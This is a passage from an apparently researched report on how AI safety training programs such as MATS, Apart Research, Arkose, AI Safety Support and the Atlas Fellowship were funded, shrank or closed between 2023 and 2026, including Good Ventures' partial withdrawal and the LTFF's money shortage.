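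Leaf and Non-Trivial responded to the loss partly by combining under one legal organization while keeping their programs separate, according to the appeal *Help us find and support the world's most talented*. The funder Carina Initiatives agreed to support them for several years, and parents also pay for Leaf on a sliding scale. Most AI safety training programs don't have this income from parents, because few families will pay for an adult to change careers.

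The exit grants probably helped a good deal. SPARC's final grant was enough for more than a year at its 2026 costs, and Non-Trivial's was for two years. One commenter on Berger's post had worried that Good Ventures was leaving too quickly, arguing that a dominant funder should give more notice than usual when it leaves a field because all its grantees will be looking for money at once.

### Who else was asking SFF for money?

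Groups that lost Good Ventures funding had few other funders to turn to. Some found one that training programs were not relying on. The Navigation Fund, for example, agreed to support Wild Animal Initiative, the Shrimp Welfare Project and Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. Groups closer to AI safety were more likely to turn to SFF and small donors, where they competed with training programs for money.

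If Good Ventures gave about as much in 2024 as the $650 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022, its 5% limit comes to roughly $33 million a year. SFF gave about $18 million in 2022, so it could not have replaced the full amount even if it had stopped funding everyone else. The real loss was smaller, because $33 million is a ceiling and some of it belonged to animal welfare, but even one large grantee turning to SFF could have taken a noticeable share of its funding. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists $2.96 million over two years from 2023, or nearly $1.5 million a year. That equals about 8% of SFF's giving in 2022, or seven grants of the size SFF recommended for AI Safety Camp in 2025.

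It is unclear how much crowding there was. Not all of the 100 or so projects SFF was considering had lost money from Good Ventures, and the number of AI safety organizations was growing anyway. SFF's yearly totals alone aren't enough to measure the crowding, because the same budget covers less of the demand when more groups apply. The crowding doesn't seem to have lasted. In 2025 the Freedom Track alone recommended more than three-quarters of what SFF gave in all of 2022, and the camp got a main grant. Good Ventures had not yet reversed any of its exits when 2025 began, so if the exits were the main cause of the camp's trouble in 2024, SFF must have found enough new money to make up for them.

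Habryka, who built much of SFF's evaluation process, says in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he thinks SFF has been "risk averse" and particular about which grants it allows. A group that Moskovitz found too controversial could not assume that SFF would fund it.

Lightcone also appealed to the public. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, habryka (2025) asked for about $2 million to get through 2026. The post's readers are some of the people most likely to give to a small AI safety course or camp, so the appeal could compete with those programs for donations. But training programs also use what Lightcone provides. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports that around $500,000 of the previous year's funding went to Lighthaven, which ran more than 35 programs and large events.

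Training programs may also have lost a possible funder. Lightcone had been developing Lightspeed Grants, a system to help donors besides Tallinn fund important causes. Habryka says he largely stopped because Open Philanthropy would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong. The 2023 grants support this, since $370,000 of the $2.96 million was an exit grant for Lightcone's other work. This part of the withdrawal therefore began the year before Good Ventures' announcement. Neel Nanda asked why Open Philanthropy should have paid for a system that would mostly distribute Tallinn's money. Habryka accepted that leaving it to Tallinn was not a crazy decision, but complained that Open Philanthropy's staff had also discouraged him from working on it.

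### Did a grant have to be obviously safe?

Habryka made a broader claim in an April 2025 podcast. According to Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this sharply limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, a project had to be good and carry little risk to Moskovitz's reputation. He said it also had to look safe at first glance, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

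If Habryka is right about the last point, small and unfamiliar training programs were at a disadvantage even when they were uncontroversial. Explaining a $50,000 course in a new country can take as long as explaining a $5 million grant to a well-known institute, so the course is a poor use of a donor's limited attention. Berger's warning about grants that draw on Good Ventures' bandwidth supports this. But no known training program outside the groups for teenagers has traced a rejection to this cause. AI Safety Camp's rejection in early 2023 came before the period Habryka describes.

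Moskovitz disputed the emphasis on reputation. A LessWrong comment on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* quotes his earlier statement that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He also listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as constraints tighter than money. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings while confirming the general picture. Moskovitz's earlier comments partly support this. In June 2024, he first called Habryka's guess "basically right", when it covered both damage to his reputation and other costs of supporting "weird" projects. He took this back after readers reduced it to public relations. Both men therefore agree that Good Ventures turned down some work for reasons other than its cost or likely benefit. They disagree about whether "reputation" is a fair name for those reasons, and about whether the decision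 was wise.

Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end of the podcast. The hosts acknowledged that the result was one-sided. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, had already explained much of its position in late 2024. He wrote that most outside guesses about why it had rejected a project were wrong, and that Good Ventures was among the most flexible of the AI funders it advised. Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other donors, and over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money to work on catastrophic risks, including to some groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

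Habryka was not convinced, and estimated that about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures. He offered to bet that the share was above 90%. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own team, but gave no overall figure. He acknowledged that the other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. A program that Good Ventures would not fund could still apply and hope for an introduction to other donors, but its chances were worse.

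Habryka had also said that Open Philanthropy avoided anything even slightly right of center, and a reader replied in the thread on lost funding that this was false. The clearest counterexample from other readers was a 2021 grant to a group at the American Conservative Union, but that is weak evidence of Good Ventures' preferences in 2024. Muehlhauser confirmed a narrower claim, that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He added that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, but good proposals were scarce.

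### Less than 5% of the money

Good Ventures' defenders could fairly say that the change was small and that Good Ventures was honest about it. It gave upper limits for the cuts, told the affected grantees first and did not blame Open Philanthropy. No public evidence contradicts its figures. Its total giving was due to rise, and few large donors would have spent so much time answering critics on a public forum. Some readers also thought projects were better off with a funder who believed in them than with a reluctant one.

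But the percentages are shares of Good Ventures' budget and don't show how much grantees lost. The Shrimp Welfare Project got 80% to 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy, so a tiny share of the donor's budget was most of the project's. The figures also leave out projects that staff would have recommended in future, or that founders decided not to start. Berger agreed that his staff would face more constraints. Habryka predicted that they would no longer be able to make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Someone who was apparently Berger replied, accepting "non-trivial" but saying that whether the shift was "huge," as Habryka had called it, was a matter of judgment.

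The announcement should have listed the work Good Ventures was leaving, though Habryka did not regard the omission as dishonest. Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over some of that work, but most of them could not easily find out what it was, so several readers asked for a list. Applicants had the same problem. The organizer of a summer camp that taught both AI safety and careful reasoning could not tell from the announcement whether it was still worth applying.

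Berger called the dependence on one donor a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes. Moskovitz agreed that he did not want to be the only large funder. He wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like progress toward having several large funders, and that he had become fixated on the problem again once FTX was gone.

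## Which programs closed or nearly closed, and was lack of money the cause?

AI Safety Support, the Atlas Fellowship and Arkose all stopped between 2023 and 2025, and Apart Research came within weeks of losing its staff. Lack of money explains what happened to Arkose and Apart better than it explains the other two. Arkose wanted to continue but could not pay for another year, and Apart was in the same position until donors funded it. AI Safety Support also ran out of money, but by then its head no longer wanted to run it. The Atlas Fellowship had received a $2 million grant seven months before it closed, and it had other reasons to stop.

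### AI Safety Support, 2023

AI Safety Support helped people who wanted to work on AI safety but knew nobody in the field. It offered a friendly first conversation, free health coaching, a newsletter, a Slack workspace and a popular page of links. The FTX Future Fund gave it $200,000 in 2022. In 2023 it ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on its application.

The program's head then announced an "indefinite pause". The Australian charity behind it continued to host other people's projects, so only the support work ended. AI Safety Quest, a newer volunteer group, took up some of that work.

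When asked, the head said that burnout and lack of funds were both causes. The announcement asked people not to offer money, because even with a full grant the head would not have wanted to be in charge when the group next had to raise funds. Someone else who knew the group thought the cause was entirely financial, and pointed out that people who don't get paid tend to quit. The two accounts partly agree, since much of the head's burnout came from searching for money. A grant might have prevented the burnout if it had come earlier, but could no longer undo it.

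### How the LTFF's silence put off another donor

A few weeks before learning why the LTFF was so slow, the head had been talking to a person rich enough to pay for AI Safety Support for a whole year. This donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided. The reasoning seems to have gone as follows:

1. The LTFF knows this kind of project well and has had the application for a long time.
2. The LTFF has enough money to pay for the projects it likes.
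3. If it liked this one, it would have paid by now.
4. It must therefore have concerns that an outsider can't see.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was short of money and had put on hold applications that it would normally have funded. The fund's head said it would already have rejected AI Safety Support if the project had been below its usual bar for funding.

Much depends on that assumption. In an invented example, 70 of 100 projects are good and 30 are doubtful. A fund with plenty of money pays most of the good ones promptly and spends its time arguing about the doubtful ones. A fund short of money can still reject doubtful projects quickly, but has to keep good ones waiting.

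| | Good projects still waiting | Doubtful projects still waiting | Chance that a waiting project is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund has plenty of money | 14 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 44% |
| Fund is short of money | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 90% |

A donor should be 70% confident in a project from this group before hearing about the delay. The same delay should lower that confidence to 44% in the first case and raise it to 90% in the second.

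The actual delay was less encouraging than the case in the second row. The LTFF was delaying only the lower-rated applications that passed its bar, so a delayed project was good enough to fund but not among the managers' favorites. The donor would have been right to infer that the LTFF was not very enthusiastic about the project, but that is a much weaker reason to refuse funding than a hidden problem.

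The head didn't learn about the shortage until a few days after announcing the pause. If the head had known a few weeks earlier, they could have corrected the donor's mistake, which they thought might have helped with both the LTFF's and AI Safety Support's money problems. The head therefore asked the LTFF for better communication more than for faster decisions. The LTFF could have told all its applicants that it was short of money and that a delay did not mean a rejection. This would not have committed it to funding anyone, whereas a fund may be reluctant to tell a particular applicant "we like this but can't pay" because the applicant could take it as a promise.

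Outsiders sometimes suspect that one funder's withdrawal led others to withdraw, when the others may have decided independently. In 2025, someone suggested that other funders had abandoned the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, because one major funder had pulled out. Another person replied that several funders who were happy to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered the group and turned it down for their own reasons.

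### The Atlas Fellowship, 2023

The Atlas Fellowship was for high school students and covered much more than AI. At its launch in 2022, it offered about 100 students a free summer program and a $50,000 scholarship each. The scholarships alone would have cost about $5 million, as much as Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund each gave for the first year. That summer it ran five 11-day programs in Berkeley for 111 fellows from 18 countries.

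After FTX collapsed, Atlas Fellowship cut its scholarship to $10,000 per fellow for its second year. This saved up to $4 million, based on a maximum of 100 fellows. Open Philanthropy kept funding the program, bringing its total to $8.8 million. The last $2 million dates from April 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*.

Atlas Fellowship closed seven months later. In its *November 2023 Update* (2023), co-founder Jonas Vollmer gave three reasons. He had hoped to expand the program to hundreds of students a year, but funders were now unlikely to support that. The program had helped talented young people start ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. And with AI advancing so quickly, he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

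The first reason concerns money for growth rather than survival. Scholarships for 100 fellows, plus $1,000 each for 100 finalists, cost about $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy's last two grants totaled $3.8 million, which probably covered a program of that size, including staff, travel and housing. With 300 fellows, the scholarships alone would have cost $3 million a year, and the FTX Future Fund could no longer help pay for them.

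Vollmer's first two reasons are probably connected. Open Philanthropy had raised its bar at the end of 2022, and Atlas would have had a better case for expansion if it had met its founder's hopes. Open Philanthropy's rating of Atlas is unknown because Vollmer withdrew his offer to have its tier published. But his admission about results is fairly credible, since the head of a program has little reason to understate its success in a farewell letter to students and their parents.

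The third reason would have applied even with unlimited funding. Atlas's staff had attractive alternatives and took them. If money had been the only problem, they could have kept a smaller program going, as AI Safety Camp's organizers did. FTX's collapse made the closure more likely, but Atlas is a poor example of a program that closed for lack of money.

### Apart Research, 2025

Apart selects people in stages. Anyone can join one of its weekend hackathons, which it calls sprints. Teams with promising results can spend about four weeks in the Studio turning an idea into a research proposal. Some then join the Lab Fellowship for three to six months and write a paper, with a research manager to keep the project on course. By the spring of 2025, Apart counted more than 3,500 participants in 42 sprints, 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed publications.

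Half a year earlier, Apart Research had seemed to be doing well. Its fellowship had grown from 17 to 35 people between the first and third quarters of 2024, and it was raising money to run throughout 2025 and 2026. It told small donors that their gifts could add an improved website, a second conference place for each team, or more work on existing research projects. These items cost between $7,000 and $30,000 each and gave no indication that wages were at risk.

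In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, Apart Research warned that its funding would run out in June. It asked for $954,800, enough for 12 months:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Eight full-time staff | $691,200 |
| Travel, conferences and other program costs | $156,000 |
| Software, office and other overheads | $60,000 |
| Fiscal sponsorship | $47,600 |

(A fiscal sponsor is a charity that lets a project use its legal status and looks after its accounts. Apart's sponsor was Ashgro, the next venture of AI Safety Support's former head.)

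Apart also said that smaller sums would keep its research and events going, with about $239,000 lasting three months and about $477,000 lasting until the end of the year. With $120,000, it said, it could maintain its position in the field and develop some automated tools, but would have to cut staff and all its programs.

With three weeks left in its appeal, Apart Research had only $346 in pledges on Manifund and needed $10,000 before it could receive anything. One supporter, who had taken part in a hackathon and given about $300 the previous December, asked whether a major funder had suddenly withdrawn, why Apart had no reserve, and whether it had hired eight people too quickly.

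Apart's leader said the immediate cause was a rejection from the LTFF. Apart had been confident of getting the grant because it had achieved more than it promised under its previous one. According to the leader, Apart's application was the second-highest rated of those its evaluator handled, but the LTFF was short of money and rejected the request as too large. Apart had not realized how severe the fund's shortage was.

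This is only the applicant's account, but it fits the LTFF's reduced ambitions by late 2024. The LTFF had given Apart $272,800 that March, and another grant of that size would have taken about a quarter of a $1 million budget. Like AI Safety Support's potential donor, Apart mistakenly assumed that the LTFF had enough money to fund the projects it liked, and Apart planned its payroll on that assumption.

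The leader's second explanation was that Open Philanthropy had not paid for Apart's growth, for reasons the leader found hard to work out. The leader denied some readers' guess that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Apart. It had made several small grants, which were very important to Apart but made up a minority of Apart's income. Apart could get money for particular research projects fairly easily, but that money could not support the whole organization. For general support, Apart relied mostly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF.

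The leader also accepted some of the blame. Apart had based its growth projections on the rise in its funding between 2022 and 2024, and expected donors to give more as AI became more powerful. Its new budget was 40% higher than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12 months. Its money would have lasted longer at the 2024 level of spending. The leader partly defended the decision to expand because AI was developing so fast, and added that the budget had grown by no more than 50% in a year.

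Apart had also handled funders' doubts poorly. Its staff were seldom in San Francisco or London, where they could have met grantmakers, and they often learned of a concern only after the funder had decided. Its applications had included too few personal stories, which persuaded donors more than Apart's leader had expected. These admissions suggest that some funders had reservations about Apart as well as limited budgets. Either a shortage of money or an unconvincing application can lead a funder to reject a borderline applicant, who usually can't tell which was the cause.

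Apart made its appeal late because it was waiting for funders to answer. Their slow replies used up most of the time it could have spent looking for money elsewhere.

### What Apart kept and what it cut

The campaign reportedly closed at $619,921, which is 65% of the goal, or nearly eight months of the full budget. The $346 was a misleading sign, partly because Apart also accepted gifts outside Manifund. Regrantors on Manifund gave Apart roughly $115,000 in the cycle that began in April 2025. It is unclear who gave most of the rest, or whether the reported total includes grants that Apart might have received anyway.

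Apart changed its leadership in the middle of the campaign. Replying on Manifund to a comment from Austin Chen about the change, the team said that co-founder Esben Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive, and that his main task was to find a replacement. Kran was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organization. The team thought the two organizations would help each other, but the timing was awkward because donors were deciding whether to rescue an organization whose co-founder was about to spend more time on something else.

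By November 2025, Apart Research had about four full-time staff, half the number in its budget. Its own counts suggest which work suffered:

| | Spring 2025 | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints so far | 42 | 45 | more than 50 |
| Sprint participants | more than 3,500 | more than 5,000 | more than 8,700 |
| People supported in the Studio | 40 | 45 | – |
| Lab fellows | 105 | 105 | more than 100 |

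The hackathons continued to grow, while the Studio and the fellowship took few or no new people. Apart may not have updated every figure, since its publication count also stayed at 22 in November even though it reported a newly accepted conference paper. But the pattern makes sense, because a hackathon can take two or three times as many people at little extra cost, while each fellow needs months of attention from a research manager. Apart reported that it was at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants.

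Sponsors and partners helped keep the hackathons going. The largest, held in November 2025 with BlueDot Impact, drew more than 1,000 people, and sponsors provided over $20,000 in prizes. Other organizations can commission a hackathon on a subject they care about and recruit from the participants. METR, which evaluates AI models, had used Apart in this way to create hundreds of test tasks.

Outside judges also do some of the reviewing. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging a sprint in September 2026 that attracted 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Schipper reviewed eight reports, and Apart estimated that each would take 20 to 30 minutes, including written feedback. At that rate, reviewing every entry once would take 78 to 117 hours. An organization with four staff could hardly do that alone every few weeks.

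In November 2025, Apart sought roughly $80,000 for a communications specialist, $90,000 for another research project manager and $100,000 for an engineer. Those three hires would have nearly restored the team it had budgeted for in the spring.

The crisis did not close Apart, which was still active in late 2026, but the people who most wanted its longer and more expensive training had fewer chances to get it. Apart Research's *About* names Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, one of its engineers at the time of the appeal, as chief executive. Apart's own research now focuses on harmful manipulation by advanced AI. It is a registered charity in its own right and accepts donations. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) lists its next event for December 11 to 13.

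### Arkose, 2025

Arkose advised experienced machine learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers. Vael Gates founded it, and it started with a team of three and money from SFF. Its staff emailed 200 to 500 researchers a week, mostly people with papers at leading conferences, and 2.3% responded. On a call, an adviser explained the risks of advanced AI, linked safety research to the person's work and suggested jobs, grants or courses. Arkose could then introduce the person to one of 41 experts.

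Direct outreach did reach newcomers. Of the people who came through it, 46% had known nothing about AI safety, and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. But of the 56% of calls for which Arkose had location data, 90% were with people in the usual places, the US, the UK or Europe.

Several weeks before it closed, Arkose posted on the EA Forum that it needed $200,000 beyond its remaining money to run for another year. Neel Nanda, a Manifund regrantor, suggested that it also ask for funding on Manifund, and it did. One person expressed interest in giving $8,000 if the total came close to the minimum. Arkose later withdrew the request, and then announced that it was closing for lack of funding.

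In its closing post, Arkose reported that over the past year it had applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work and several minor ones, and had received very little feedback, often none. Its earlier appeal had sounded more hopeful because several funders had told Arkose that it was close to their bar. The two accounts are compatible, since an applicant can be told that it is close without being told what to improve. Arkose did not want to redesign its program by guesswork with little money left.

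Arkose suggested one possible reason: funders may have worried that a clumsy call could make a senior researcher less interested in AI safety, and that such people are hard to win back. Arkose had also changed directors. It says Victoria Brook took over from Gates after more than six months of calls, so a new leader probably did most of the search for funding. No funder has publicly given the change of director as a reason.

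### How strong was Arkose's evidence?

Arkose spoke with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Only 52% gave feedback, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That makes about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke with. The true share could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the others would have said yes, to 89%, if all of them would have. It is likely to be below 78%, because people who liked the call were probably more willing to fill in the form.

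A bigger weakness is that people answered the survey immediately after the call, when they could report intentions but had not yet acted on them. A better sign is that 114 people, more than a third of the total, set goals and agreed to let Arkose check on their progress. Arkose also sent a form after six months and reported that people had taken concrete steps. It published few details to protect their privacy, but offered potential donors summaries of particular calls.

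Cost could also have made funders hesitate. Arkose expected to hold 300 to 800 calls in the next year, so the $200,000 would have paid for them at $250 to $667 each. At its past rate of about 200 calls a year, each call would have cost about $1,000. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of people had only one. AI Safety Camp's organizers estimated that their program cost $600 to $3,000 a person for about three months of part-time work.

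Arkose thought, reasonably, that bringing a professor into the field even one to three months sooner was a great result. A professor can also bring students and a laboratory, so a few such successes could justify the cost of hundreds of short calls. But without public examples, outsiders could not check how many there had been.

### Why did Apart survive when Arkose closed?

The amount they needed doesn't explain it. Arkose could have run for a year on less than Apart needed for three months.

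Apart had many more people to ask for donations than Arkose did. Thousands had taken part in its hackathons, often in teams, and some had found jobs or published their first paper through its fellowship. Its donation page carried 36 testimonials, and supporters added more in the comments on Manifund. Arkose's professors and engineers could probably afford larger gifts than many hackathon participants, but most of them had spoken to Arkose only once. Arkose was also cautious about privacy, so it could not use its best results in its appeal.

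The two organizations also set very different conditions for accepting donations. Apart could receive money once it had $10,000 in pledges, and it explained how it would use any total from $120,000 upward. Arkose wanted gifts only if they added up to the full $200,000. This protected donors from paying for a program that was about to close anyway, but it also meant that an early donor's $8,000 would achieve nothing unless others gave another $192,000. Apart could also shrink from eight staff to four and still run hackathons. Arkose had less room to cut because it was already small and its main activity was phone calls by staff.

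Apart also had more financial flexibility because of its other income, which came from research grants, sponsors and partners that paid for events. Arkose reported no comparable income from partners, and its known support came from SFF.

Apart could also explain its main rejection to donors. If the LTFF had liked the application but could not afford to fund it, other donors had no reason to treat the refusal as a warning. AI Safety Support had lacked this information in 2023. Arkose could say only that several funders had found it not quite good enough, which was honest but encouraged donors to trust those funders' judgment.

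Apart survived and Arkose closed, but that does not prove Apart was the better program. Neither organization published its bank balance, and the funders who turned them down have not publicly explained their decisions. Arkose might have survived if it had accepted a smaller sum and asked again six months later, or it might have spent the money and closed anyway. A single gift of $200,000 would have kept it open for another year. It is unclear whether many modest gifts or one or two large donors saved Apart.

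## Which programs grew in the same years, and who paid for them?

In May 2025, when Apart Research was close to losing its staff, Open Philanthropy awarded MATS $23.6 million over two years. MATS had grown from 31 fellows and 7 mentors in its first full-scale program to 98 fellows and 57 mentors three years later, according to its *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2025*. Open Philanthropy paid for most of that growth. Some other programs changed their subject, location or funder, but it is harder to show that money was the reason.

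### Short of money with 50 scholars

MATS says on its Manifund page that it grew from 30 scholars and 5 mentors to 60 scholars and 15 mentors in about two years. But in late 2023, it told donors that it was "funding constrained", with enough money for about 50 scholars and 23 mentors in the cohort starting in January 2024. It wanted to add 10 to 15 scholars, at $21,000 each, and up to seven mentors from organizations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

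MATS got most of what it asked for. The cohort had 63 scholars, according to MATS's review of that winter. Manifund donors paid for 8.5 of them at an actual cost of $22,400 each, or about $190,000. MATS especially thanked the regrantor Tristan Hume, who presumably gave most of this money. MATS does not seem to have added the seven mentors, since its review gives the final number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another.

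MATS also made room by cutting stipends from $40 an hour to $30. It had surveyed former scholars, who said they would have accepted the equivalent of $13.50 an hour on average. About a third said they would have come without a stipend, some because they had savings or a job to return to. MATS acknowledged that the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, and it had heard of one person deterred by the new rate.

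MATS estimated that the stipend cut made room for about 18 more scholars, a figure that seems to count only the stipend budget. AI Safety Support paid the stipends, and Open Philanthropy gave it $732,631 for that winter's program. That grant would cover ten weeks of stipends for about 61 people at the new rate or 46 at the old one. But scholars also needed housing, food and office space. At $22,400 a scholar, the saving of $4,000 each would have paid for about 11 more people, which is still more than the Manifund donors supported.

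Because of the shortage, most mentors got fewer scholars than they had requested. MATS gave each place to the mentor for whom one more scholar seemed most valuable, so an experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a new mentor got one. MATS could afford coding tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants.

Apart and Arkose had much more serious funding shortfalls than MATS. MATS prefers to spend its money on the next cohort rather than save for later ones, so it will want more money at almost any size while it is turning away good applicants. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants that winter, and 1,220 people applied for the following summer. At one point it also had an Open Philanthropy grant that covered 12 months of running costs but not another cohort, so a failed appeal would mainly have meant a smaller program.

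In the spring of 2024, MATS again expected less funding than it wanted for the summer, then announced that it needed no more. This was probably because of new Open Philanthropy grants, including $3 million that arrived on June 11. Manifund donors had become less important. In late 2024, Kidd estimated that these donors had supported about 11 extra scholars in total, only two or three more than after the first winter.

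### Open Philanthropy's grants to MATS

Open Philanthropy's initial grant was $195,000 for the first program, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) received much of the early money because it was MATS's fiscal sponsor until MATS became an independent charity in 2024. AI Safety Support received other grants for MATS, which is how it could handle nearly $2 million for the program in 2023 while its own coaching service ran out of money.

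The first big increase in MATS funding came with the third cohort. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists about $1 million for the second cohort. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* lists about $2 million for the third, and the grant to AI Safety Support brought that cohort's total to $3.6 million. This total was nearly three times what the FTX Future Fund had given six smaller training programs combined.

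Open Philanthropy also paid for some scholars to continue after the main program. Its *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records a grant to Conjecture, an AI company, for an extension in London. A later extension supported up to 10 mentors and scholars, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*.

The grants became larger from late 2023. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* lists $2.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists an award from the next year that covered two cohorts, and Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a two-year grant that was not tied to any cohort.

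| Awarded | Amount | Recipient | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $195,000 | BERI | First program | Good Ventures |
| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | BERI | Second cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | BERI | Third cohort | Good Ventures |
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support | Third cohort | Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | $245,000 | Conjecture | London extension | Open Philanthropy |
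| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | AI Safety Support | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | $428,942 | BERI | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $2,641,368 | BERI | MATS program | Good Ventures |
| November 2023 | $732,631 | AI Safety Support | Winter 2023–24 cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | AI Safety Support | MATS program | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | $3,382,029 | MATS | Sixth and seventh programs | Open Philanthropy |
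| October 2024 | $709,567 | AI Safety Support | Extension | Longterm Wiki |
| December 2024 | $660,000 | MATS | – | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | $2,321,550 | MATS | Research costs, winter 2024–25 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $23,648,000 | MATS | General support for two years | Longterm Wiki |

These grants total about $43 million, more than half of it from the last one. The true total is probably higher. MATS's *Financial Transparency* shows $20.0 million in cash from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025. One payment that July was almost exactly half of the two-year grant, but nearly $6 million of the 2025 cash doesn't match any grant in the table.

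That $20.0 million was 96% of the cash MATS received in 2025. Excluding transfers from BERI, its former sponsor, MATS received about $706,000 from other donors in 2024 and $430,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 sum was one gift of $584,000 through the charity Founders Pledge, and the largest gift in 2025 was $289,000 from SFF. Kidd had told Manifund donors that diverse sources of funding were very important, but MATS became more dependent on one funder as it grew.

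### What the money bought

In an appeal for 2026, Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and said it supported 100 fellows twice a year. Each additional fellow cost $40,800. At that price, two cohorts of 100 would cost about $8.2 million a year, leaving around $3.7 million of one year's share of the two-year grant for other costs. Kidd was asking for money to add a third program each year, expand the other two to 120 fellows each, and fund a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

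MATS went ahead with much of this plan. Its *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then ran its first autumn program from September 28 to December 4, 2026, as part of what it called a shift to three fellowships a year. The autumn stipend was $5,000 a month, and MATS offers $6,400 a month for winter 2027, a third more than the $4,800 it settled on in 2023. It is unclear who paid for the extra cohort. MATS lists no cash gifts for 2026, although the second half of the two-year grant should have been due by then.

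The number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows. In 2023, MATS considered mentors' time its tightest limit, and 95% of mentors said that taking on another scholar would slow their own projects. By the summer of 2025, 115 people had applied to be mentors, about twice as many as MATS used. Several mentors can share a project, so the 2026 numbers do not mean that each fellow has a mentor almost to themselves.

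Well-known mentors probably helped MATS raise money. MATS says its funding for each program depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors. A grantmaker with little time can judge 20 established researchers more easily than 60 beginners. Habryka had judged AI Safety Camp by its project leads, who often had much less experience than MATS mentors.

Kidd told donors that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety, and that 10% had founded organizations or teams in the field. MATS was responsible for only part of this. In the winter of 2023–24, 24% of scholars said they might otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one. Mentors predicted that 41% of the scholars they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year.

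### Scholars still had to find their next funding

More scholars named funding as an obstacle to a career in AI safety at the end of that winter's program than at the beginning. Only a lack of publications was more common. In the previous cohort, funding had become less of an obstacle during the program. MATS suggested that the change might be because fewer mentors had hired their scholars immediately this time. It also noted that scholars worry less about money at the start because they have just received a grant.

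Poor grant writing doesn't explain the increase. At the start of MATS, 69% of scholars weren't confident they could submit a grant proposal, and by the end 82% were confident. MATS designed its research-plan assignment around the LTFF's application form, and 30 of the 42 scholars who applied to the fund to continue their work received funding.

MATS has since made this step easier by letting fellows apply for an extension, which about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received. Extensions last six months by default, and MATS arranges $7,680 a month for living costs and housing, plus $8,000 a month for computing. The LTFF's closure in August 2026 was therefore less serious for MATS fellows than it would have been three years earlier. But if Coefficient Giving also pays for most extensions, a fellow's training and next position now depend on the same funder.

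### ERA and Pivotal

ERA, a summer research fellowship in Cambridge, England, once covered several risks to humanity's survival and later narrowed to AI. In January 2024 it received $1,015,101 for a fellowship on the risks of advanced AI, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance*. It had also received support in January 2023.

The award made an AI fellowship possible, but ERA may have decided to focus on AI before it applied, rather than changing its subject to get the money. Open Philanthropy's team for this kind of grant also supported broader programs. It funded Pivotal's fellowship, which included biosecurity, and in 2025 it recommended $244,728 for a fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. ERA could probably have applied with a broader program, though it might have received less.

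Pivotal began as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI). Open Philanthropy gave it two grants totaling $286,500 for its summer fellowship. In 2024 the organization changed its name and moved the fellowship to London, where it ran for nine weeks with a £5,000 stipend for each fellow. The fellowship continued to cover AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity.

Pivotal Research told a reader who asked about the move that only the fellowship had relocated, not the whole organization. It moved mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on these risks. The team had also learned that a seasonal fellowship is a poor way to build a new hub, because most participants leave when it ends. Access to mentors mattered little, since most meetings would be online. The name changed because the organization no longer worked only in Switzerland.

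The reader had pointed out that London already had similar programs nearby, while mainland Europe had few. Pivotal largely agreed and said it was considering future projects outside the established centers. Nothing in its explanation suggests that a funder asked for the move or that it saved money.

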